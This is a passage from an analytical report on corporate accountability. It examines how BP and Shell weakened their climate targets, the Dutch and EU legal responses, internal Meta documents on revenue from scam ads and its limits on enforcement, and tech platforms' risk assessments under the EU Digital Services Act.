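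Intensity figures are also hard to check from outside. BP's 2024 update gave its 2019 intensity as 79 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy, but its *Sustainability Report 2025* gives the 2019 figure as 84 grams. The 2025 result was 79 grams, which BP counts as a 7% reduction, enough to meet its 5% target, but which would be no reduction against the old baseline. The old baseline is probably not the right comparison, because the energy covered fell from 20.3 exajoules for 2019, as reported in 2024, to 7.9 exajoules for 2025. This drop suggests that BP now counts a narrower set of sales, and a company that changes its method should restate its baseline. Still, a reader who sees only the 7% cannot tell how much cleaner the products have become.

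### BP's pledge to produce less

In February 2020 BP said it intended to reach net zero emissions by 2050. That August it announced a plan to shrink its main business, which was unusual for a large oil company. It expected to cut oil and gas production by at least one million barrels a day by 2030, or 40% from 2019, according to a copy of the announcement in DirectorsTalk's *BP sets out strategy to deliver net zero ambition*. It expected emissions from burning the oil and gas it extracted to fall by 35–40%.

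BP tightened some of its other climate aims in February 2022, but a year later it weakened its target for cutting production. It now planned to cut output by about 25% and the resulting emissions by 20–30%. Bernard Looney, then chief executive, said the world wanted secure and affordable energy as well as lower-carbon energy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made that a serious argument and had also helped make oil very profitable. BP did not put the change to a shareholder vote. At its next annual meeting, a resolution to align its 2030 Scope 3 targets with the Paris climate agreement won 16.75% of votes, Morningstar reported.

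By 2023, emissions from the oil and gas BP extracted were 13% below the 2019 level. That was within the revised 2025 target of a 10–15% cut, but well short of the original target of 20%. These emissions had been rising since 2021.

BP gave up the production pledge altogether in February 2025. Its shares had done worse than those of Shell and Exxon, and the activist investor Elliott had built a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025). In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP said it would raise oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on lower-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year. It gave cash flow, returns and long-term value for shareholders as its reasons. The chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, called earlier optimism about the speed of the energy transition "misplaced",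 The Guardian reported.

BP now aimed to produce 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It had produced 2.36 million in 2024, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025), so the new plan left little room for growth. Headlines about BP ramping up production were a little misleading, since the larger change was that BP no longer planned to cut output.

BP's *Our net zero ambition and aims* (2025) lists the climate aims the company kept. BP slightly loosened the aim for its own operations and lowered its 2030 target for reducing the carbon intensity of the products it sells from 15–20% to 8–10%. It dropped the only emissions aim that directly limited how much oil and gas it could extract. One of its 2020 aims had been to tie more of employees' pay to cutting emissions, but the four "primary targets" of 2025, which BP planned to use in setting pay,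 concern cash flow, debt, costs and returns.

BP judged its plans to be consistent with the Paris agreement in 2020, in 2024 after weakening its production pledge, and in its report for 2025, after dropping the pledge. Under the agreement, governments aim to hold global warming well below 2°C. BP argues, correctly, that many global pathways would meet the Paris goals, so nobody can derive a single correct output for one company. But if a 40% cut, a 25% cut and roughly flat production all count as consistent, the standard does not constrain the company much.

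Investors disagreed about what BP should do. At its 2025 annual meeting, more than 10% of shareholders voted against re-electing the chair, for the first time in at least a decade, according to The Guardian's *BP suffers investor rebellion at first AGM since climate strategy U-turn*. The asset manager Rathbones objected that BP had rewritten its climate aims for the second time in two years without offering a vote, according to a list of investors' reasons published by PRI, a responsible-investment network.

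In April 2026, BP's board asked shareholders to revoke two resolutions, from 2015 and 2019, that oblige the company to publish additional climate information. The proposal needed 75% of the vote and won about 47% (Quartz, 2026). The chair, Albert Manifold, said there still seemed to be "overwhelming support for the direction of travel". He may well be right, since shareholders can want BP to produce more oil and still want to know how that affects the climate. Just under 82% voted for Manifold, whereas directors usually get close to 100% (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*).

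BP's board had set the production target itself and could withdraw it by announcement, much as AI developers have rewritten some of their own safety commitments. Shareholders had voted in the disclosure duties, so the board needed their consent to remove them and did not get it. A new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, took over in April 2026 and is due to present an updated strategy in December, according to Dow Jones' *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026).

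### Shell's targets and the Dutch courts

Shell relied more heavily on an intensity target. It had promised to cut the intensity of the energy it sells by 20% between 2016 and 2030, and by 45% by 2035. In March 2024, its *Energy Transition Strategy 2024* changed the 2030 target to 15–20% and dropped the 2035 target, while keeping the goal of net zero by 2050. Shell said it now expected to sell less electricity because it was concentrating on more profitable customers. Selling less renewable power can raise a firm's intensity even if it sells no more oil, as would happen if the firm in the invented example gave up its 25 units. Shell attributed its decision to drop the 2035 target to uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition.

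Shell added an ambition to cut absolute emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15–20% between 2021 and 2030. This limits oil more tightly than an intensity target would, but it excludes natural gas, which Shell intends to produce more of. In February 2026, S&P Global said BP, Shell and TotalEnergies were all favouring oil and gas and planning to cut their clean energy investments.

In May 2021, a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie. The court based its ruling on the duty of care in Dutch law, which it interpreted using the UN Guiding Principles and other sources. The order covered all three scopes of emissions, but for customers' emissions it required Shell to make a serious effort, not to guarantee a result.

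The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45% in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to reduce its emissions, but it found no scientific basis for binding one company to a specific Scope 3 percentage. The 45% figure is a global average, and different countries and industries may need to move faster or slower. The court gave the example of a customer who switches from coal to Shell's gas, which increases Shell's emissions but reduces global emissions. It also doubted that an order would work, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and another dealer would take over the trade. Shell's own plans for Scopes 1 and 2 already went further than Milieudefensie asked. The judges warned that investing in new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty to reduce emissions.

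Shell had won, but the court still found that it has a duty to cut customers' emissions, though for now Shell decides by how much. Milieudefensie argues that this duty is too weak without a required figure, and took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Shell told the judges that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an opinion from the court's Advocate General. Meanwhile, Milieudefensie has sued Shell again, this time over its plans to expand gas production, according to NL Times' *New lawsuit against Shell as oil and gas giant takes step* (2026).

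### Whether demand alone sets emissions

Oil companies say that they meet demand and do not create it. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, said after the appeal that a court ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for petrol, diesel or gas. BP has written a version of this argument into its targets. Its 2020 aim for the products it sells was unconditional, but its current aim depends on "supportive government policies" and on customers' demand becoming less carbon-intensive.

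The argument is strong for filling stations. If Shell closes one, drivers will go to the next, and the same oil will leave the ground. It is weaker for oilfields. When a producer withholds a barrel, the price rises slightly, so other producers pump a little more and customers burn a little less. Suppose a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by *d* per cent and raises other producers' output by *s* per cent. Each withheld barrel then reduces world consumption by about

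*d*/(*d* + *s*) barrels.

The companies' reply is exactly right only if *d* is zero, that is, if customers never respond to price. If *d* and *s* are equal, withholding a barrel reduces consumption by half a barrel. In a study of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline from Canada to the United States, Erickson and Lazarus (2014) estimated that each additional barrel produced would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. The figure depends on assumptions about *d* and *s*, which are hard to measure, and it probably varies with market conditions. If it is roughly right, a production cut of a million barrels a day would have reduced consumption by several hundred thousand barrels a day, which is substantial but less than a simple count of BP's Scope 3 emissions would imply.

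This calculation assumes that the oil stays in the ground. If a company reduces its output by selling fields, the buyers immediately replace almost all of it. The companies' argument that rivals would replace any oil they declined to produce therefore also counts against some of the progress they report. BP cannot consistently make this argument and also present the emissions of businesses it has sold as a reduction that helps the climate.

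Companies can also influence demand. Half of BP's ten original aims were meant to help the rest of the world reach net zero, for instance by arguing for carbon pricing and leaving trade associations whose climate views it could not accept. BP retired these as separate aims in 2025, though it says some of its earlier aims are now part of its ordinary management. A company whose targets take demand as given should at least disclose what it is doing to change that demand.

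Some courts have become less willing to treat customers' emissions as someone else's responsibility. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from burning its oil and gas, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026). On 13 November Norway's Supreme Court annulled the production approvals for three oilfields in a case about the environmental assessment of fossil fuel projects. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) finds both advances and setbacks in that judgment. Neither ruling sets a percentage target for an oil company.

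### What companies have to disclose

EU law addresses the problem through companies' business models. The November 2025 draft of the reporting standards, which Shift quotes, would require a company to disclose the "key elements of its general strategy and business model" that relate to its material impacts, risks and opportunities. Under double materiality, an oil company could hardly omit customers' emissions on the grounds that they cost it nothing. The reporting rule covers only what a company says about its plans, but the EU's separate due diligence directive requires companies, where relevant, to make "necessary modifications" to their business plans and strategies to prevent or end harm.

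The EU's sustainability reporting and due diligence laws now apply to far fewer companies, after legislators agreed a simplification law, Omnibus I, in December 2025. Reporting had been due to cover large companies with more than about 250 employees, and now starts at 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The due diligence threshold rose from those same two figures to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and companies have until July 2029 to comply. Foreign companies qualify by their turnover inside the EU, and BP and Shell, both British, are large enough to remain covered. The more important change for them is that the due diligence law no longer requires a climate transition plan. Under the original directive, they would have had to adopt and carry out a plan compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

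Studies of earlier, mostly voluntary disclosure give some reason to doubt companies' judgements of what is material. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used a language model to analyse the annual reports of companies that had endorsed a set of climate disclosure recommendations. The companies wrote mostly about governance and risk management, which the recommendations ask every company to cover. They wrote much less about strategy and targets, where disclosure depends partly on the company's own view of what is material. This does not prove that they were hiding anything, since governance is easier to describe than strategy, but investors would have learned most about future sales from the information on strategy and targets.

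Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), writing in *Nature Climate Change*, studied 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on them. The researchers found no significant change in share prices or environmental ratings in response to the failures, and the press covered only three of them. Announcing the targets, however, had improved the companies' press coverage and ratings. This suggests that companies gain from announcing a target and lose little by quietly dropping it. BP dropped its promise openly, and the document that sets out its current aims still includes the versions from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so anyone can see what it gave up.

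## Fraudulent advertising at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can separate its harmful sales from the rest more easily than an oil company can. Fraudsters buy some of the advertisements on its platforms, and Meta can refuse to sell to those it identifies. The company took in $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all of it from advertising.

Most of what outsiders know about how Meta has handled these customers comes from internal documents that its finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote between 2021 and 2025. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described the documents in November and December 2025, in prize-winning articles that The Pulitzer Prizes have republished. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". His caution is reasonable because outsiders depend largely on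 the passages Reuters chose to quote.

### The 95% rule and penalty bids

Advertisers compete for space on Meta's platforms in an automated auction. The highest bid does not always win, because Meta also credits each ad with a value for quality, which includes its relevance to the audience. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), from a lawsuit against Meta by the County of Santa Clara in California, gives an example in which a $2 bid with a quality value of $2 beats a $3 bid with a quality value of 50 cents.

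Before the auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans advertisers who score 95% or more. Since 2024, likely fraudsters below that level have had to pay more to win, a surcharge Meta calls a "penalty bid".

If the scores are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers who score 90% are fraudsters, and Meta still sells them ads. Meta has reason to be cautious about bans, since one could ruin an honest small business that finds its customers on Facebook. A surcharge is sensible in principle because it discourages suspected fraudsters without requiring Meta to be nearly certain of fraud, but Meta keeps the extra money. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, argues that the surcharge is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to deter the people who place them.

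Whether a surcharge raises or lowers revenue depends on how many suspects it drives away. Suppose suspected fraudsters buy 100 advertising slots at $10 each, which brings in $1,000, and honest advertisers would have paid $9 for the same slots. Meta then adds a surcharge of $3. If the suspects still buy 80 slots at $13 and honest advertisers take the other 20 at $9, Meta earns $1,220. It has removed a fifth of the suspect ads and made 22% more money. If the suspects buy only 10 slots, Meta earns $940, which is 6% less than before. With *k* suspect ads remaining, its revenue in dollars is

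13*k* + 9(100 − *k*) = 900 + 4*k*,

so the surcharge raises revenue if *k* is above 25 and lowers it if *k* is below 25. A complete ban would bring in $900. In this example the surcharge always earns more than a ban unless it drives every suspect away, even when it earns less than doing nothing.

Stone said the policy was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests over the following months, reports of scams fell and total advertising revenue dropped slightly. If so, Meta did not profit from the policy overall, which counts against the harshest reading of it. But the relevant alternative was banning more of the suspects, which would probably have cost Meta more and stopped more fraud.

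The fall in reports is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that each week users filed roughly 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but users who get no response when they report a message may well stop reporting ads too.

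Meta also applied the surcharge to at least one of its 200 biggest advertisers, Beijing Tengze Technology, after finding in 2024 that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta says it later cut ties. Reporters who visited the company's registered address found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing.

Meta's rules on repeat offences also favoured large customers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after catching it promoting financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Part of this gap might be fair, because a retailer with a million ads will attract more mistaken strikes than a shop with ten. A limit on the proportion of bad ads would account for that difference without giving big spenders extra chances. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's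 business integrity work, recommends something similar for the agencies that bring in advertisers. Meta could measure each agency's violation rate and "just fire your worst-performing customers", Leathern told Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*.

### How much money came from scams

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found that it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected number. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta also said that fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue, which means the share could still be almost as high as projected. The projection also covered illegal gambling,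 so it was not an estimate of fraud alone.

Meta made a narrower estimate that is harder to dismiss. It calculated that it earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and that it showed users these ads 15 billion times a day. Its safety staff also estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Uren doubts that this last figure is strong evidence about advertising, since it may include cases where a fraudster found the victim elsewhere and only used WhatsApp to talk.

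Meta's figures could also be too low because an ad can be fraudulent without breaking Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest, they wrote, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to represent large technology companies.

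### The revenue guardrail

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a February 2025 document. The limit covered both scam ads and honest ads the team blocked by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

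Meanwhile, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a celebrity or a brand. If the team had used its whole allowance to remove these ads, and nobody had bought the empty slots, it could have removed about 4% of them.

Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and some of the other evidence supports this. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together had brought in $67 million a month, so two months without them would have used up almost all of the $135 million allowance. The comparison with $3.5 billion may also exaggerate how little the team could do. In the invented auction, banning $1,000 worth of suspect ads costs Meta only $100, because honest advertisers take the slots. If Meta counted losses this way under the guardrail, $135 million would have let the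 team ban far more ads. Still, a team can infer what its managers expect from even a flexible limit, and this one did not distinguish between income from fraud and income from honest customers.

In October 2024, Meta executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with a "moderate" approach to reducing the problem. They then settled on cutting the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could meet such targets by earning more from everything else. An oil company's emissions-intensity target has the same weakness. Meta's revenue rose to about $201 billion in 2025. If its income from banned ads had stayed at $16.6 billion (10.1% of 2024 revenue), the share would have fallen to 8.3% without any enforcement. That drop is about two-thirds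 of the one planned for the first year.

Meta's staff also compared the revenue at stake with the expected penalties, which are *R* and *L* in the earlier model. Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. In November 2024 its staff wrote that the $3.5 billion it earned every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

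However, Meta came to see scams as a greater danger to itself. In 2022 it had classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem of bad user experience. By 2025 it gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of legal, regulatory, reputational and financial risks. According to one analysis, European and British rules that would make Meta liable for users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

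### The China team

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these advertisers in 2024, over a tenth of its revenue, and calculated that about 19% of that money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta sold most of the ads through 11 large agencies, which passed accounts on to smaller ones, so it often did not know who the advertiser was. Meta also gave the large agencies special protection. When its systems flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days.

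Meta set up a team to deal with banned ads from China. During the second half of 2024, these ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from the country. Late that year, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document, Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

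Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. In February 2025 managers gave up on making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said they did so to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

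Banned ads' share fell during the crackdown and rebounded after enforcement eased, which is fairly good evidence that the crackdown worked. A fall alone might have meant that scammers were leaving for other reasons. But Meta had no comparison group and changed several policies at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much of the rebound came from closing the team and how much from readmitting agencies. Stone's explanation is also possible in principle, because the staff might have prevented more fraud elsewhere. Meta's main public evidence for that is a drop of more than half in user reports of scam ads.

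At 2024 sales, the ten percentage points that the team removed were worth about $1.8 billion a year, before subtracting revenue from any honest ads that replaced them. Half a year's worth would be more than six times the guardrail that Meta set for its vetting team a few months later.

After the team closed, Meta's staff found that half of the advertising from newly verified agencies, which was worth $240 million a year, broke Meta's rules. Stone said the company responded by restoring the freeze on new agencies in late 2024. In May 2025 staff identified 800 accounts that had spent $28 million on banned ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the money came from accounts with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, another answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

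The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and first checked that colleagues who worked on advertising growth had no objection. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

In 2024 Meta also hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, which warned that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption in the Chinese advertising market. Unlike many of the auditors in Gujarat, Propellerfish did not soften its findings for its client. But the report was for Meta's own use, and no regulator was expecting it.

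The reporter Horwitz tested the agency system from outside by telling three small agencies that the ads would break Meta's rules and paying each $30 or less to set up an account. The ads advertised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta showed them to over 20,000 people, and its AI tool offered extra versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

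### Verifying advertisers

Unlike the opioid wholesalers, whose files on suspicious customers were often nearly empty, Meta measured the fraud in detail, traced much of it to particular agencies and found measures that reduced it. The clearest example is advertiser verification, which checks the identity of everyone who buys an ad. Without it, a banned fraudster can return with a new email address.

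Google had announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers. Meta's staff concluded that doing the same would reduce scams and that they could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. They also estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to run worldwide and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at 2024 levels. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025, then postponed and finally cancelled the announcement. Its strategy was to be "reactive only", accepting full verification where the law required it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and denied that Meta had tried to stall regulators.

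In 2024 Taiwanese authorities told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and it rushed to comply.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls since then, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced other measures. Some of this improvement meant more scam ads for people elsewhere, because when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its system showed the same ad more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Staff noticed that both the revenue and the harm were moving, and concluded that verification would have to be global to reduce fraud overall.

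Meta feared that Japan would introduce a similar law, so it tried to make scam ads harder for regulators to find. Japanese officials were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching its ads. Staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the law, and Meta adopted the method in other countries.

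Stone said this wasn't misleading, since Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion did help users, but officials were treating their searches as a sample of all the ads on Meta's platforms. After the clean-up, that sample had a much smaller share of fraudulent ads than the rest. Outsiders could therefore no longer use library searches to measure the wider problem, though Meta still could with its internal estimates.

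### Lawsuits, new targets and the European Commission

Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The figure was 55% in 2024. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as "your local ice cream shop". When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, the company said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

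A revenue-based target can leave out many advertisers, because large companies account for much of the spending. In November 2026, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of advertisers had passed verification, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Google instead measures the share of ads people see, and states in *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* that its programme covers more than 98% of them.

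Meta also reports that it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. This shows considerable effort, but the 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

Three American authorities have sued Meta over scam ads. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued first (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025), followed by Santa Clara County in May 2026. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Because all three suits draw on the Reuters articles, they add less independent evidence than three separate investigations would. Santa Clara's complaint attributes some of Reuters' wording to Meta, including the statement that fines "would be much smaller than Meta's revenue from scam ads".

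Rhode Island wants the court to appoint a monitor and make Meta hand over its profits from the ads. If Meta expected to lose whatever it earned from fraud, it would have little financial reason to tolerate suspected fraudsters.

Private plaintiffs have had a harder time. In one case over fake investment ads, Meta invoked Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from most liability for what other people post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another judge dismissed a case about AI-assisted investment scams on federal securities law grounds,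 without deciding whether Meta had done enough.

The largest threat so far comes from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires big platforms to assess their own risks every year and reduce them. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the law by failing to protect users from scam ads. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), notes that Meta had identified the risk, which then stayed "largely unchanged" over its first four annual assessments. The Commission also found the assessments inadequate, for example in how they dealt with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It wants Meta to know who is behind the ads it shows, for instance by verifying advertisers.

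Stone replied, "We flat out reject this," and said the Commission had overlooked work that users do not see (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. That is twelve times the maximum fine Meta had anticipated in its internal documents, and more than it expected to earn in a year from its highest-risk scam ads.

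## Risk assessments of social media under EU law

The Digital Services Act, the law behind the European Commission's case over scam ads, requires the largest online platforms to assess the harm their products may cause. The companies write the assessments, auditors they hire check them, and the Commission can step in if it doubts the result. A social network's assessment must cover the features that earn it money, such as an endless feed of recommended videos.

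### From assessment to audit

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify and assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year. These fall into four groups: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing. Each company must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how its own systems contribute, including the recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees next) and the system that selects ads. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them.

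The company must then reduce the risks through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" (Article 35). It must also pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37) and publish the risk assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information (Article 42).

As in Gujarat before the experiment, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Article 37 bars fees that depend on the result and excludes auditors who sold the company related services in the previous year. But auditors can audit the same platform for ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat, so they can still hope to be rehired. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X, formerly Twitter, is addressed to the directors of the X subsidiary that provides the service in the EU. Its appendices cover the auditor's independence and sampling methods. Sampling can show whether a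 company followed its procedures, but it is probably less good at showing whether the company looked for the right risks.

Publishing risk reports gives outsiders a check that Gujarat's residents lacked, but it has worked imperfectly. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission handled a journalist's request for X's risk report, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. X later published the report with redactions.

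In a client briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May objects that Articles 34 and 35 rely on "self-incrimination", because companies that earn money from engagement must explain how their platforms are bad for users. The firm argues that the law or official guidance should therefore define the risks clearly. That seems fair, and vague definitions also help companies that want to find less risk. A company that rates a risk as high has to show that it has dealt with it, perhaps by changing a profitable feature. If it rates the risk as low, it has less to do, and any penalty for underrating the risk may be years away. In December 2023, the Commission began investigating how X manages the risks of its recommender system. The investigation was still open in January 2026, when the Commission widened it.

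### What the published assessments contain

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, read three years of risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), it reports that the documents, each more than 100 pages long, became better organised but hardly more informative. Platforms listed their categories of risk and their criteria for severity, but did not explain what level of risk they considered acceptable or which measurements had led to a particular rating. X, for example, sorts its risks into three tiers without disclosing the thresholds between them.

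Advertising received particularly little attention. YouTube discussed privacy mainly in terms of third parties obtaining users' data, and did not assess how its own profiling and targeting affected people's rights. The reports also rarely show how algorithms affect users, except those that moderate content. ECNL also says that platforms shared no information about these other algorithms, which is too strong because TikTok's 2025 report has a section on its recommender system.

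Much of the evidence in the reports does not support the conclusions that companies draw from it. X said that users had appealed against about 2% of the posts it labelled as restricted in reach, and that it had overturned 1% of those decisions. It concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. By the same method, YouTube's moderation would be 49% accurate, because in the first half of 2025 it reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users complained about. The YouTube figure is surely too low, since people mostly appeal when they think they have been wronged. The X figure could be too high, because X decides the appeals itself. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the platform missed.

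TikTok cites the number of videos it removes before anyone reports them as a sign that its moderation works. Like Meta's count of deleted scam ads, this number cannot show how much the company missed. ECNL is an advocacy group that judges the reports against its own recommendations, but anyone can check these faults.

Outside the EU's rules, companies disclose even less about the risks of their advertising. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) examined 14 of the world's largest digital companies and found that only Alphabet disclosed any assessment of how its targeted advertising affected human rights. That disclosure came from a civil rights audit covering moderation on Google's advertising platforms, and it was unclear whether the audit was part of a regular process. Meta and Microsoft had become less open about whether they did such assessments. For the third time in a row,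 no company earned more than half of the available points on targeted advertising.

Companies were more willing to describe their algorithms. Meta now gives more detail on how it ranks and recommends content, and Ranking Digital Rights praised TikTok for explaining its recommender system clearly. But a company can explain how it selects videos without examining whether they keep a 14-year-old awake. The index also measures only what companies disclose, and some know considerably more than they publish.

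### TikTok's assessment of its own feed

In its 2025 assessment, TikTok comes fairly close to describing the problem with its "For You" feed. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok acknowledges its recommendations may narrow what people see and contribute to longer use. TikTok also accepts that watching many similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm someone's wellbeing even if every video complies with the rules.

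TikTok grouped concentrated content with extended use, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", and gave the whole category a single set of ratings. It rated the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, with an overall risk of medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Outsiders cannot tell from these ratings how much the feed contributes to the risk, or whether TikTok thinks the risk is worse for children than for adults.

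The evidence for the drop from medium-high to medium is also weak. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or mental health. The report does not state how many similar videos TikTok allows. To support its rating, TikTok cites its removal of 20,766 videos about suicide and self-harm and 57,325 about dangerous activities after users reported them. These removals do not show whether dispersion works, because it applies to videos that do not break the rules. Even if TikTok removed every prohibited video, it could still show a depressed teenager sad videos all evening.

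*From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examines whether platforms' risk assessments attribute risks to the platforms' own structure or to misuse by others. TikTok accepts that its recommender system plays a part, but it also writes that risks to adults may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which makes it easier to justify offering users a timer than changing the feed.

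The Commission took a much less favourable view in February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission thought TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. An EU official quoted by RTÉ said several of TikTok's assessments had "really serious shortcomings", and officials pointed out that TikTok's advertising income depends on keeping people on the platform.

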